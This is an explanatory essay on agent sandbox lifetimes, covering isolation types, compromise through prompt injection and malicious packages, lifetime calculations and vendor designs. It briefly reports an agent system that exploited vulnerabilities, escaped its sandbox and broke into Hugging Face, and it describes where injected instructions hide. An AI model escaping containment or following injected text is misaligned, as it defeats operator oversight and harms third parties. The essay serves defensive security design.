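# How long an AI agent's sandbox should live: compromise, isolation and performance

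## Agents, sandboxes and what a compromise is

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task on a computer by running shell commands, editing files, installing software and testing the result. Nobody can fully predict which commands the model will choose, so careful operators run them in a sandbox, a restricted environment (a process, a container or a virtual machine) without free access to the machine underneath. Someone has to decide when to start each sandbox, whose work to run in it and when to destroy it. These decisions affect security, because an intruder who gets into a sandbox and no further can stay only as long as the sandbox exists. They also affect performance, because a new sandbox takes time and memory to start.

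A short sandbox lifetime limits how long a compromise lasts, but it does not prevent harm before the sandbox ends. For example, an attacker can steal a password in the first seconds.

### The agent loop and its two lifetimes

The controller is a program outside the sandbox that calls the model, keeps the conversation and sends actions to the sandbox. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The controller sends the request to the model with a list of available tools. The model returns an action, such as a command that runs the test suite. The controller passes the command to the sandbox, which executes it and returns the output. The controller adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating this loop until the model signals that the task is finished. Each action is called a tool call. A run is one task carried out by one agent from start to finish,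 usually with many tool calls. A session is a series of runs for the same user, in which later runs continue the work of earlier ones.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) identifies three properties of this loop that matter for security. Whatever a tool returns enters the conversation and can influence later actions. The model chooses its tools and their arguments during the task, so a reviewer has no fixed program to check beforehand. Agents also increasingly carry memory from one session to the next, so a single piece of hostile text can affect later sessions.

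The agent's identity (its conversation, goals and memory) doesn't have to live in the sandbox. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that began with everything in one container. When that container failed, the session was lost, and engineers had to try to revive unresponsive containers. Anthropic then moved the controller and the event log out of the container. If a container dies, the controller now reports a failed tool call to the model, which can request a new container built from a standard recipe. If the controller crashes, a replacement resumes from the last event in the log. The change also saved time, because sessions that don't need a sandbox no longer wait for one. Anthropic reports that the median wait for the first piece of output fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile by over 90%.

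Open-source agents show the same separation in varying degrees. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 coding agents. OpenHands keeps its controller on the host machine, talks to a small server inside the container, and stores the conversation as a series of events that it never alters. DARS-Agent returns to an earlier point by resetting the container and replaying every action up to that point. So a conversation can be enough to rebuild a sandbox, though the replay takes longer the further the work has gone. Replaying also repeats any mistakes, such as installing a bad package.

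### Kinds of sandbox

Sandboxes differ in where the boundary lies, and most of the differences concern the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices.

- A restricted process is an ordinary program whose access to files and network the kernel limits; it normally uses the host's own files and installed software, where a container brings its own.
- A container has its own file system and its own view of processes and network, but it shares the host's kernel with every other container on the machine.
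- A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so code inside it must break through the software that runs the virtual machine before it reaches the host.
- A language-level isolate puts the boundary inside a language runtime, such as the engine that runs JavaScript in a browser, so that many isolates can share one process.

Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, sorts the market along these lines, into shared kernel, separate kernel and language runtime. The usual argument against running hostile code in containers is that they share a kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a microVM system for agents, states that a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them. gVisor is a halfway option, a program that answers a container's requests to the operating system in the kernel's place. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a sandbox service for training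 agents began with gVisor alone and later moved some of its load to microVMs, which also behave more like ordinary Linux.

Weaker boundaries tend to start faster. In *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, Varda, Pai and Gupta say a container takes hundreds of milliseconds to start and uses hundreds of megabytes of memory, while an isolate takes a few milliseconds and a few megabytes. They write for Cloudflare, which sells isolates, but they acknowledge that security bugs are more common in the JavaScript engine than in typical virtual-machine software. They also note that slow starts tempt operators to keep containers warm and reuse them for several tasks. Any of the four kinds of sandbox can live for a second or a month, but they differ in how much startup time and memory a short life requires.

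Many agents run without a sandbox. Of the 13 agents Rombaut examined, three run commands directly in the user's shell and five rely on Docker containers. Fewer than 40% of the coding-agent users Prasakis surveyed ran their agents in a sandbox, though he recruited respondents through his own network and university and treats the result as anecdotal. When an agent has no sandbox, the relevant lifetime is that of the user's laptop.

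Where there is a sandbox, operators have a number of ways to supply it and to end it:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Cold start | Creating a sandbox from nothing when a request arrives |
| Single-use pool | Sandboxes that the operator starts in advance, gives to one run each and then destroys |
| Recycled pool | Sandboxes that return to the pool after a run and serve another |
| Template | A saved state of a prepared sandbox, made before any untrusted work, from which the operator copies new sandboxes |
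| Checkpoint | A saved state of a sandbox or agent, made during its work, so that the work can resume or go back |
| Reset in place | Returning a used sandbox to its clean starting state without destroying it |
| Idle timeout | A rule that destroys a sandbox after a set time without work |
| Maximum age | A rule that destroys a sandbox at a set time after its creation, however busy it is |

### How a sandbox becomes compromised

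A sandbox is compromised when something in it acts against the interests of the sandbox's operator or user, whether an outsider or the agent itself put it there. A compromise can begin with instructions hidden in content the agent reads, malicious or vulnerable software the agent installs, or the agent's own unauthorised actions.

Hidden instructions are known as prompt injection. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats them as the primary threat to coding agents and lists several places they appear, including malicious repositories and pull requests, the history of a code project, and the configuration files that tell an agent how to behave. Podala Narasimha adds a plain log line written by a program that the attacker controls. The model does not reliably distinguish text it should work on from instructions it should follow.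 The hidden instructions end up in the conversation, which the controller keeps outside the sandbox. Destroying the sandbox removes whatever the agent did in response but not the instructions themselves, so the next sandbox may receive the same hostile commands.

Malicious software can do harm without such a trick. A package can be malicious from the start, or an attacker can take over a respectable one. Prasakis also mentions agents installing malware when the model hallucinates a plausible package name and an attacker has already published something under it.

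The agent can also do damage without an outsider's involvement. Podala Narasimha lists model error, hallucination and runaway feedback loops among the threats. Prasakis cites a more serious case, in which an agent system at OpenAI found and exploited a chain of vulnerabilities, escaped its sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. After such an escape, destroying the sandbox may achieve very little.

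Both authors design for the worst case and assume a fully hostile agent, whatever the cause. This seems right for deciding how strong the isolation should be. The cause still matters for deciding when a sandbox should end, because the operator can use it to locate the compromise. A bad package is in the sandbox's files, so a new sandbox without those files is free of it. An injected instruction is in the conversation. A tendency of the model itself comes back with every new run.

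### One bad package, four endings

On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of litellm, a Python library for calling language models, on PyPI, the public index from which most Python software comes. A developer at the company FutureSearch found the attack when a plugin inside the Cursor coding tool pulled in litellm as a dependency of a dependency. Version 1.82.8 contained a file that Python executes every time it starts, and this file launched a second Python process. In *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* (FutureSearch, 2026), the developer stresses that the attack involved no prompt injection, only a dependency that a tool downloaded automatically. Schaumann's public notice, *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026), lists both credential theft and a backdoor.

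That happened on a developer's own machine. The same could happen in a sandbox if a coding agent, while working on its failing test, installed a package of the same design. The package would read any credentials it found, send them out if the network allowed it, and leave a background process that waits for the attacker's commands. The installation would report success, and the agent would continue working.

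If the controller destroys the sandbox after that tool call, the background process ends almost immediately, but the installed package, which the agent presumably wanted, is also lost. To continue, the controller must either reinstall the package or carry the installed files into the next sandbox. Either can bring the process back, because the first Python program to start there will launch it. The carried files are an example of durable state, which is anything the operator keeps outside the sandbox and loads into a later one, such as workspaces, agent memory, caches, checkpoints and credentials.

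If the sandbox lasts until the end of the run, the process can spend the rest of the task reading every file the agent opens, picking up credentials that arrive later, and changing the code that the agent is about to hand over. The process ends with the run, and the next run starts clean unless it installs the same package or inherits something the process altered.

A sandbox that lasts for the whole session gives the attacker persistence, meaning the compromise outlasts the run in which it began. When the user returns the next morning with a different project and different keys, the attacker's process is still running and can read them. The damage is, however, limited to one tenant, a person or organisation whose data and credentials the operator must keep from other tenants.

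If the sandbox is returned to a recycled pool, even that limit no longer applies. The process is now residue, which means any memory contents, processes and files that a run leaves in a sandbox, and the next run may belong to a different user. Podala Narasimha warns that a sandbox that persists across users becomes a channel for contamination between sessions. A reset in place might remove the process if it reaches everything the package touched. If it misses something and no maximum age applies, nothing guarantees that the compromise will ever end.

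The first theft is the same in all four cases. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that the malware ran on install and sent credentials and files to a remote server, so even the shortest of these lifetimes could have ended too late to prevent it. Datadog Security Labs' *Litellm And Telnyx Compromised On Pypi* (2026) tells defenders to assume that any machine or automated build job that installed the bad versions exposed all its credentials. It makes no exception for build jobs, even though they often run in environments that exist for a single job. Only measures other than a shorter lifetime help against this theft, such as keeping credentials out of the sandbox, as Anthropic does, or blocking its outbound connections.

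### What the designer trades

The designer of such a system trades off how long a compromise lasts, how well agents are separated from each other, and how much time and memory the sandboxes use.

Of these, duration depends most directly on the sandbox's lifetime. NVIDIA describes a range of acceptable practice, from a sandbox that exists for one command to a virtual machine that the operator rebuilds every week. A week gives a background process a long time to run. It is also long enough for the sandbox to accumulate cached credentials, old source code and forgotten scripts, so a late intruder finds more to steal than an early one.

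Separation is about whether one agent's work can reach another's, and a short sandbox life does not guarantee it. Containers that run side by side share a kernel even if they run for only ten seconds, and single-use microVMs that load the same writable cache are connected through it however briefly each one runs.

How much the time and memory matter depends on the work. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a process-level sandbox, notes that containers and microVMs can be disproportionate for a 50-millisecond Python call. In a run that takes many minutes, most of them spent waiting for the model, the same overhead is hard to notice, and NVIDIA judges that the overhead of virtualisation is often modest compared with that of the model calls. Besides starting up, a fresh sandbox may also have to copy the repository and reinstall its dependencies before the agent can do anything useful.

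## Calculating how long a compromise lasts and how many runs it reaches

The four endings of the litellm example differed in how many later runs the attacker's process could reach and how long it kept running. A designer can estimate both before choosing a lifetime, using the chance that a run compromises its sandbox, the number of runs the sandbox serves and the rule that ends it. The chance of compromise is usually a guess, so the results are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting incidents.

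### The share of runs affected

Suppose every run has the same probability p of compromising its sandbox, and the sandbox serves n runs before the operator destroys it. A run counts as affected if the compromise begins during it or began in an earlier run. Run k escapes only if none of the first k runs caused a compromise, which has probability (1 − p)^k, so a compromise reaches run k with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging this over all n runs means summing a geometric series, which gives:

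share of affected runs = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)^n) / (np)

For illustration, let p be 0.001, or one run in a thousand:

| Runs per sandbox (n) | Share of runs affected | Chance of a compromise by the last run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.55% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

With single-use sandboxes, the share is p, and the only way to get below that is to make a compromise less likely. With reuse, the share is close to p(n + 1)/2 as long as np is well below 1, so increasing the runs per sandbox tenfold raises the share roughly tenfold.

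The formula assumes that runs are independent and equally risky. They usually aren't, because some users work with untrusted repositories every day and others never do. Suppose the same average risk comes entirely from a tenth of the sandboxes, where p is 0.01, while the others face no risk. At 100 runs per sandbox, a compromise reaches 37% of the runs in the risky tenth but only 3.7% of all runs, compared with 4.9% when the risk is spread evenly. Mixing risky and safe work in the same sandboxes therefore lets compromises reach more runs. Correlated risk also weakens the case for single-use sandboxes. While a popular package is malicious, it compromises every new sandbox that installs it, however short the sandbox's life.

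The formula also assumes that nobody notices the compromise. If the operator instead has a probability d of noticing it and replacing the sandbox after each affected run, the share of affected runs settles at p/(p + d(1 − p)), even if sandboxes would otherwise last forever. That share is about 1% with d = 0.1 and about 9% with d = 0.01. Even poor detection therefore limits the spread, as long as each run offers an independent chance of noticing. This is a strong assumption, because malware that evades a detector once will probably evade it every time.

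The most pessimistic assumption is that a compromise reaches every later run. Some runs may escape it, because a tampered Python library doesn't affect a run that uses only JavaScript, and a reset in place may clean the sandbox between runs. If each reset succeeds with probability d, the expression for detection applies again. A reset that works nine times in ten lowers the share of affected runs to 0.11%, barely above the single-use figure. But a reset that misses a hiding place once will probably miss it after every run, in which case the original formula applies.

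### The time that remains

An attacker's process can also work between runs, so the length of a compromise matters as well as the number of runs it affects. If every sandbox lives for a fixed time L and the compromise begins at a random moment in that time, the time remaining is equally likely to be anything between zero and L, and averages L/2. A sandbox that always lives eight hours gives an intruder four hours on average and eight at most.

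When lifetimes vary, half the average lifetime is too low an estimate. A random moment is more likely to fall in a long life than in a short one, in proportion to their lengths. Weighting each lifetime by its length, and then taking half of it, gives:

mean remaining time = E[L²] / (2E[L])

where E stands for the average. Suppose half the sandboxes live one hour and half live 15. The average lifetime is still eight hours, but the long-lived sandboxes account for 15 of every 16 hours of sandbox time, so nearly every compromise begins in one of them. The average of L² is (1 + 225)/2 = 113, and 113/16 is about 7.1 hours, against four hours for the fixed lifetime. The same expression can be written as half the average lifetime plus the variance divided by twice the average, so any spread in lifetimes adds to the intruder's time.

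Assuming that the compromise happens at a random moment is optimistic. A bad package would usually arrive near the start, while the agent is installing dependencies, when almost all of the sandbox's lifetime remains. A cautious reviewer would therefore plan for a compromise that lasts the full lifetime, L, and treat L/2 as the favourable case.

### Why an idle timeout sets no limit

Serverless platforms, which run customers' short functions on demand, commonly rely on an idle timeout. According to *Serverless Security*, a study by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Amazon's Lambda service normally removed an instance after 10 to 15 inactive minutes. Every new request restarts the timeout, so an instance that keeps receiving requests can live longer than that.

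Suppose requests arrive at random at an average rate a, each takes a negligible time, and the operator destroys the sandbox after an idle time T. Let S be the expected survival, counted from a request. The sandbox first waits for the next request or the timeout, whichever is earlier, and this wait lasts (1 − e^(−aT))/a on average. With probability 1 − e^(−aT) the request comes first, and the sandbox has an expected time S ahead of it again. So S = (1 − e^(−aT))/a + (1 − e^(−aT))S, which solves to:

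expected survival = (e^(aT) − 1)/a

With a timeout of ten minutes:

| Average traffic | Expected survival |
|---|---|
| One request every 10 minutes | 17 minutes |
| One request every 5 minutes | 32 minutes |
| One request every 2 minutes | 4.9 hours |
| One request a minute | 15 days |

The request rate and the timeout are both in the exponent, so small changes to either have large effects on how long a sandbox survives. At an average of one request every two minutes, raising the timeout from 10 to 20 minutes raises the expected survival from 4.9 hours to about a month. The expected time remaining after a request doesn't depend on the sandbox's age, so an intruder who arrives with a request can expect as much time in a week-old sandbox as in a new one.

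Real traffic is less steady than the formula assumes. A quiet night would end a sandbox that should last two weeks by the formula, and a platform that spreads its requests over many sandboxes leaves each with less traffic. But Unit 42 describes how an attacker could keep a compromised instance alive by sending it occasional requests, while reading what other users send to it. Praetorian, a security company, did something similar when it tested a build service and captured other users' GitHub tokens. The platform capped each execution at 15 minutes, so Praetorian's engineers had to keep invoking the function to keep the same sandbox running past the cap and stop the function from restarting in a clean environment.

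A maximum age closes this gap, because traffic can't extend it. The idle timeout is still useful for freeing memory. The operator also has to decide what happens to a run in progress when the sandbox reaches its maximum age. If the run may finish, the sandbox can live for the maximum age plus the longest run the controller allows.

### Detection and reinfection

A compromise lasts until the sandbox is destroyed on schedule or the operator discovers the compromise and responds, whichever comes first. Suppose the operator responds after a random time that averages 24 hours, with the same chance of a response in every hour. If m is the response rate (here 1/24 per hour) and the compromise begins at a random moment in a fixed lifetime L, the mean duration is 1/m − (1 − e^(−mL))/(m²L). Detection then shortens the average compromise from 4 hours to 3.6 for an eight-hour sandbox, and from 84 hours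 to about 21 for a virtual machine that the operator rebuilds every week. A team that needs a day to respond therefore adds little protection to sandboxes that last a working day, and monitoring matters most for long-lived ones.

Alerts are rarely conclusive, and replacing a healthy sandbox wastes work. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) treats the decision whether to replace a node that may be compromised as the machine replacement problem from operations research, in which the owner of a machine that may be failing weighs the cost of replacing it too early against the cost of running it broken. A controller on each node makes this decision, while a controller for the whole system decides how many copies of the service to run. An operator of agent sandboxes could likewise replace a sandbox early when suspicion is high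 and otherwise let it run until its maximum age.

If a new sandbox has the same flaw as the old one, or its agent reads the same hostile file, the attacker gets in again. Suppose this always takes ten minutes from the start of a sandbox, perhaps because that is when the agent opens the file. A sandbox that lives eight hours is then compromised for 98% of its life, and one that lives an hour for 83%. Shortening the lifetime helps a lot only as it approaches ten minutes, and below ten minutes the attacker never gets in. Files carried over from the old sandbox can let the attacker back in immediately, in which case no lifetime is short enough to prevent the compromise.

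Research on a related defence, which changes the platform beneath a program at intervals, has found the same limit. *Quantitative Analysis of Active Cyber Defenses Based on Temporal Platform Diversity* (2014) points out that the changes don't remove vulnerabilities, only make them more complicated to exploit. Still, *Multiple OS rotational environment an implemented Moving Target Defense* (2014) describes penetration tests of a system that rotated between operating systems, in which the likelihood of a successful attack fell in proportion to the time between rotations. But each rotation also brought in a different operating system, so the result is weak evidence for replacing a sandbox with an identical copy, which has the same vulnerabilities.

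### FlipIt

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) studies an attacker who chooses when to strike, rather than arriving by chance, as assumed so far. In the FlipIt game, a defender and an attacker compete for control of one resource, such as a computer or a secret key. Either can move at any time, and a move takes control at once. Each move has a cost. Neither player sees the other's moves, and a player learns who was in control only by moving. Each tries to maximise the fraction of time in control minus the cost of moves per unit of time. One application the paper proposes is refreshing virtual machines, where the defender moves by rebuilding the machine from a clean image and the attacker moves by breaking into it.

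In the simplest case, both players move at regular intervals, each starting at a random point. If the defender resets every L hours and the attacker moves no more often than that, an attack lands at a random point between two resets and yields L/2 hours of control on average, the same figure as before. The game also includes the attacker's costs. If a break-in costs as much as k hours of control are worth, attacking loses money whenever L is less than 2k, so a rational attacker gives up. For example, if a break-in costs as much as three hours of control are worth, resets less than six hours apart are enough to deter the attacker.

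This changes if the attacker can learn the schedule. An attacker who knows when each reset happens can attack immediately afterwards and hold the machine for all L hours until the next one. To make the attack unprofitable, the defender must then reset at least every k hours (three in the example). A defender who can't reset that often spends resources on resets but controls the machine almost none of the time. The paper's remedy is to make the intervals random. If they follow an exponential distribution, knowing the time since the last reset doesn't help the attacker predict the next one. In simulations, the defender did better still, by 15% to 140%, when each interval was a fixed wait followed by a random one.

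Resetting at random intervals can give an intruder more time on average, as the formula for varying lifetimes shows. With exponential intervals that average L hours, an intruder who arrives at a random moment has an average of L hours before the reset, twice as long as with fixed intervals of L hours. Van Dijk and colleagues prove a matching result, that regular intervals with a random starting point beat other random schedules of the same average rate when neither player gets any feedback. A small amount of randomness may be a reasonable compromise for sandboxes. A maximum age drawn evenly from between six and eight hours gives the intruder an average of 3.52 hours, against 3.5 for a fixed seven, and prevents the attacker from predicting the exact moment of the reset. Even this is of doubtful value if malware in the sandbox reports back to its owner, who can detect each reset when the reports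 stop.

In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues apply the game to cryptographic keys, using estimated prices. An attack costs $10,000 and yields up to 10,000 keys, each worth $4 a year to the thief. At $40,000 a year for all 10,000 keys, the attack pays for itself after three months. Replacing the keys slightly more often than every three months makes the attack unprofitable, even for an attacker who knows the schedule. If each stolen key also carries a one in 10,000 chance of detection, and detection would make all the stolen keys worthless, the defender can wait 248 days between replacements. The paper mainly advises system designers to make resets easy. It recommends virtual machines because restoring a clean image takes a couple of minutes, whereas a physical machine needs a full wipe and reinstallation.

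That advice applies to agents better than the thresholds do. In FlipIt, the attacker incurs the full cost again for every break-in. But once a malicious package is on a public index, another thousand sandboxes can install it at almost no extra cost to its author, so k may be close to zero, in which case no practical lifetime would make the attack unprofitable. The game also values control by how long it lasts, so it doesn't account for a theft completed in the first second.

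### Self-cleansing servers

Yih Huang and Arun Sood of George Mason University began working on the same problem for web and name servers in the early 2000s, calling their approach self-cleansing intrusion tolerance (SCIT). They assumed that prevention and detection would sometimes fail. In *Intrusion tolerance software fortifies server* (2008), Sood argues that intruders will get in however much an organisation invests in keeping them out, and that it should aim to contain the losses. SCIT therefore controls exposure time, which is how long a server stays online before it is cleaned.

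The patent *Self-cleansing system* (Huang and Sood, 2009) describes the basic arrangement. One copy of the server is active while at least one other stands by, and an arbitration mechanism chooses which standby copy becomes active next. The system shuts down the copy that leaves service and restarts it from a clean image, whether or not anyone has seen signs of an intrusion. A paper by Huang, Arsenault and Sood (2006) applies this method to DNS servers and adds hardware that protects the rotation from corruption. A second paper by Huang, Arsenault and Sood (2006) treats the servers being cleaned as spare capacity, so that the same algorithm can manage both security and availability when a server fails.

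*Securing web servers using self-cleansing intrusion tolerance (SCIT)* (Bangalore and Sood, 2009) reports little slowdown in load tests when exposure time was cut to less than a minute. Slides by Sood report that the defence company Northrop Grumman also found a slight loss of performance as exposure time fell. These results come from SCIT's inventors and a company that supported their research, and they concern speed more than security.

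The argument for SCIT assumes that losses grow the longer an intruder stays. SCIT also requires a clean image and a rotation mechanism that the intruder can't reach. With agents, the controller rotates the sandboxes, so it has to keep working when a sandbox is compromised. The work must also survive a change of server. SCIT's developers did not aim it at services with long transactions, such as file transfers and private network connections. A web request fits easily into a minute of exposure, but a coding run may last hours. Replacing its sandbox every minute would mean restoring the agent's files each time, along with anything hidden in them.

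### Attacks that finish within seconds

One objection is that many attacks finish long before any practical lifetime ends. In their 2017 conference talk *Hacking Serverless Runtimes*, Krug and Jones argued against the belief that time limits keep serverless functions safe: "You can do a lot in 5-minutes!" Like the litellm theft, deleting a database or pushing malicious code to a shared repository is quick, and its effects outlast the sandbox. A stolen key works until someone revokes it, which may be weeks after the operator destroyed the sandbox.

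The objection is right about these harms, but others grow with time. An intruder who stays can read the work of later runs, as Praetorian's engineers did, or wait until a user with more powerful credentials arrives. Mining cryptocurrency on someone else's machine earns more the longer it runs, and an attempt to break out of the sandbox may need many tries. Krug and Jones asked cloud providers to offer a cold start as a security option, because a sandbox that stays warm lets an intruder remain between executions.

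A rough calculation shows whether the immediate theft or the later runs account for more of the expected loss. Let h be the loss from the immediate theft and v the loss from each later run that the intruder reaches. A compromise that begins in a random one of n runs reaches (n − 1)/2 later runs on average, so the expected loss is h + v(n − 1)/2. If v is a tenth of h, the two parts are equal at 21 runs per sandbox. If the later runs belong to other tenants, each with their own credentials, v is about as large as h, and the parts are equal at three runs. In that case, even an attack that takes one second benefits from sandbox reuse, because the intruder can repeat it on each new tenant. If every run uses the same data and keys, v is close to zero for theft, and a shorter sandbox lifetime does little to reduce the loss.

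## Choosing when a sandbox ends and whose runs it may serve

Because reuse does most harm when the later runs belong to other tenants, a lifetime rule has to settle whose work a sandbox may do as well as how long it lives. Designers commonly choose between five arrangements:

| The sandbox serves | What later work can inherit | What the agent loses | Suitable work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool call | Only the files and results that the controller carries over | Working directory, shell variables and background processes, after every command | Single calculations, one-off scripts |
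| One run | Only durable state, such as a saved code branch | Installed packages, build results and running servers, after every task | Bug fixes, builds, tests, training attempts |
| One session | Whatever the session's earlier runs left: files, processes, credentials | The same things, but only when the session ends | Interactive coding and data analysis |
| One tenant | Whatever any of the tenant's earlier runs left, including runs on other projects | Little, until the operator replaces the sandbox | Personal development machines, projects with slow setup |
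| A pool of tenants | Other tenants' residue, unless a reset removes it | Any assurance of finding its earlier work, since the next run may get a different sandbox | The operator's own fixed code |

### One tool call or one run

Destroying the sandbox after every tool call gives hostile code the least time to act, but it interferes with how coding agents work. An agent repairing a failing test might change directory, start a database in the background and run the test suite in three separate calls. If each call gets a new sandbox, the database is gone before the tests run. The controller can restore the files and dependencies for each call, but if that takes 30 seconds, it adds half an hour to a run of 60 calls. Turing's *Long-lived sandboxes*, part of the documentation for a sandbox service, recommends a single sandbox when a workflow needs the same file system across many commands, and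 a different tool for one short snippet.

With one sandbox per run, the agent keeps what it needs until the task is finished, and no other task inherits the sandbox. This works only if the application gives each run's sandbox a unique name. Cloudflare's *Sandbox lifecycle* gives an example for build jobs in which the application names each sandbox after the repository and commit. Requests with the same name reach the same sandbox, so two customers who build the same commit of a public repository at the same time would share one unless the application adds the customer's identity to the name.

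### One session

A user who asks an agent to load a dataset and then to plot it expects the data to still be there for the second request. A session sandbox keeps the data available between requests. A reviewer mainly needs to know when the sandbox ends, which differs a good deal between services.

OpenAI gives each session of its hosted agents a separate workspace, where files persist from one turn to the next. It can delete the sandbox after an hour without activity or keep-alive signals. But connected sandboxes receive those signals even between turns, and OpenAI documents no maximum age. Developers who want a firm limit therefore have to delete the session themselves. They need not lose the results, because OpenAI copies the contents of an output folder at the end of every turn and keeps the copies available after the sandbox expires.

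Lambda MicroVMs, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched in June 2026, have a firm limit on how long they can live. Each one is a virtual machine for a single tenant, session or job. It can suspend when idle, with its memory and disk intact, and resume when traffic returns. According to AWS's *Running and using MicroVMs*, the customer sets a maximum duration between one second and eight hours, and a separate limit on how long the machine may stay suspended. Suspended time counts towards the eight hours, so neither steady traffic nor a long pause can extend the machine's life beyond that.

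The idle rule can interrupt a working agent, because Lambda measures activity by traffic through the machine's web address. An agent that spends 20 minutes compiling code without any such traffic looks idle, and Lambda may suspend the machine before the work finishes. AWS advises customers with this kind of work to turn off automatic suspension or allow a longer idle time. The maximum duration applies either way.

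The price of running a MicroVM may push operators towards suspending it when idle, since a suspended MicroVM incurs only storage charges. InfoQ's *AWS Launches Lambda MicroVMs for Isolated Agent and User Code Execution* quotes a Reddit user who estimated that the smallest configuration they priced, with one virtual processor and 2 GB of memory, would cost $3.03 a day. The user found this more than nine times as expensive as spot capacity on Fargate, AWS's container service. The comparison is harsh because spot capacity is cheap only because AWS can take it back at short notice.

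E2B, another sandbox provider, keeps a paused sandbox's files and memory, including running processes, until the customer deletes the sandbox. This suits a user who returns after a month, but the background process from the litellm example would also resume.

Cloud coding agents often combine a new sandbox for each session with a saved starting point. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes this setup for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each cloud session gets a new virtual machine. The first session in an environment runs a setup script that installs tools and dependencies. Anthropic then saves the file system before the agent starts work, and starts later sessions from that copy. The copy therefore contains nothing that an earlier agent left behind. Packages that the agent installs during a session don't carry over to other sessions, and neither do running processes.

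Anthropic rebuilds the saved copy when the user changes the setup script or the list of permitted hosts, and otherwise after roughly seven days. This expiry matters for security as well as freshness, because if the setup script installs a malicious package, every new session starts with it until the next rebuild, even though each virtual machine is new.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses a similar cache with a shorter life. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, the cache lasts up to 12 hours, and in Business and Enterprise workspaces everyone with access to an environment shares it. OpenAI says it saves the container after the setup script has run, but also says that the cache speeds up follow-up requests. It doesn't specify whether a follow-up starts from the setup state or from the container as the agent left it. A reviewer should ask which, because only the setup state excludes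 the agent's changes.

### One tenant, or a pool of tenants

An application that uses Lambda's ordinary functions, which AWS now calls Event Functions, can end up with a shared pool without anyone choosing one. By default, AWS reuses an execution environment only for later calls to the same version of the same function. This separates AWS's customers from each other, but if a customer serves hundreds of companies through a single function, those companies take turns in the same environments.

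AWS's *Lambda isolation technologies* explains that a single process handles successive calls in an environment, so data in its memory can survive from one call to the next, perhaps for hours, as can files in the temporary folder. AWS gives the example of a function that keeps a tenant's database location and settings in memory to speed up the next request, which may come from a different tenant. The data can then leak without any attacker. If the function also runs code written by an agent, hostile code can search for leftover data or tamper with the process that will handle the next request. AWS's general description of Lambda states that Event Functions isolate each request in its own environment, but this is true only at any one moment, because later requests can reuse the same environment.

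In November 2025 AWS introduced a tenant isolation mode to close this gap. The application sends a tenant identifier with every request, and Lambda reuses an environment only for requests with the same identifier. AWS's *Tenant isolation* lists several drawbacks: AWS charges for each new environment, customers should expect more cold starts, and the mode doesn't work with provisioned concurrency or SnapStart, the Lambda features that reduce startup delays. The mode also allows at most 2,500 environments, active or idle, for every 1,000 concurrent executions. An application with 10,000 tenants and a concurrency limit of 1,000 can therefore keep an environment ready for at most a quarter of its tenants.

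The mode gives each tenant a separate environment, but all tenants share the function's execution role, which determines what the function may do in other AWS services. If the role can read every customer's stored files, hostile code in one tenant's environment can read them too, without entering another tenant's sandbox. AWS suggests passing in credentials limited to the tenant. It also recommends checking tenant identifiers carefully, since a caller who can submit another tenant's identifier can get into that tenant's environment.

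Cloudflare's best practices include reusing long-lived sandboxes, and it says one per user is often enough. On the same page, it explains that a container stops after ten idle minutes by default and loses all its files and processes. A sandbox can be long-lived even so because its name can outlive its container, as Cloudflare's *Sandbox lifecycle* for the preview of version 1.0 makes explicit. At the default settings, each user's sandbox therefore has a permanent name and runs in a series of fairly short-lived containers.

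This doesn't set a maximum age. As with any idle timeout, the same container keeps running while a user's requests keep arriving, and a setting called keepAlive prevents it from going idle at all by sending a signal every 30 seconds. Cloudflare may still replace a container after a failure or a software update, but the application can't rely on that happening by a particular time. To enforce a limit, the application must itself destroy the sandbox.

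### The case for sandboxes that stay

In *Code And Let Live*, Kurt Mackey of the hosting company Fly.io argues that disposable sandboxes are a mistake and that agents need a computer, which he defines as something with durable storage that doesn't necessarily vanish after one job. Fly.io sells such machines as Sprites, and Mackey acknowledges this commercial interest but says it doesn't make him wrong. Each Sprite starts in a second or two, has 100 GB of disk space, sleeps when idle and exists until its owner deletes it.

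Mackey's main complaint is wasted work. With a disposable sandbox, an agent may have to download a project's libraries again for every pull request, although a human developer wouldn't build a new development environment for each feature. Teams also set up external storage and databases for their agents because they can't rely on files staying in the sandbox. Time limits are another problem. Mackey estimates that the 99th-percentile agent run takes less than 15 minutes, but some jobs wait so long for other systems that they would exceed a typical sandbox's limit. An agent on a lasting machine can also watch the application it has written. Phoenix.new, a coding agent on Fly.io's platform, reads the application's logs and starts investigating when a user triggers an error.

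Most of this is an argument for keeping files. An operator can keep libraries, datasets and notes in a template or on a disk that is attached to a new sandbox. The point about time limits supports longer runs, but not reusing the same sandbox for the next run. The Phoenix.new example does require a process that keeps running, but that process is the application, not the agent's shell. An operator can run the application in its own sandbox and send the logs to the agent. Mackey accepts that developers can already arrange this, but objects that it takes extra work.

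Fly.io's own product, Sprites, makes much the same distinction. According to *Lifecycle and Persistence*, a page of the Sprites documentation, files and installed packages persist but running processes may not. A Sprite pauses after about 30 idle seconds, at first with its memory intact. If it stays idle long enough, it becomes "cold", meaning Fly.io stops the machine completely and discards the memory. After that, only processes the user has registered as services restart automatically.

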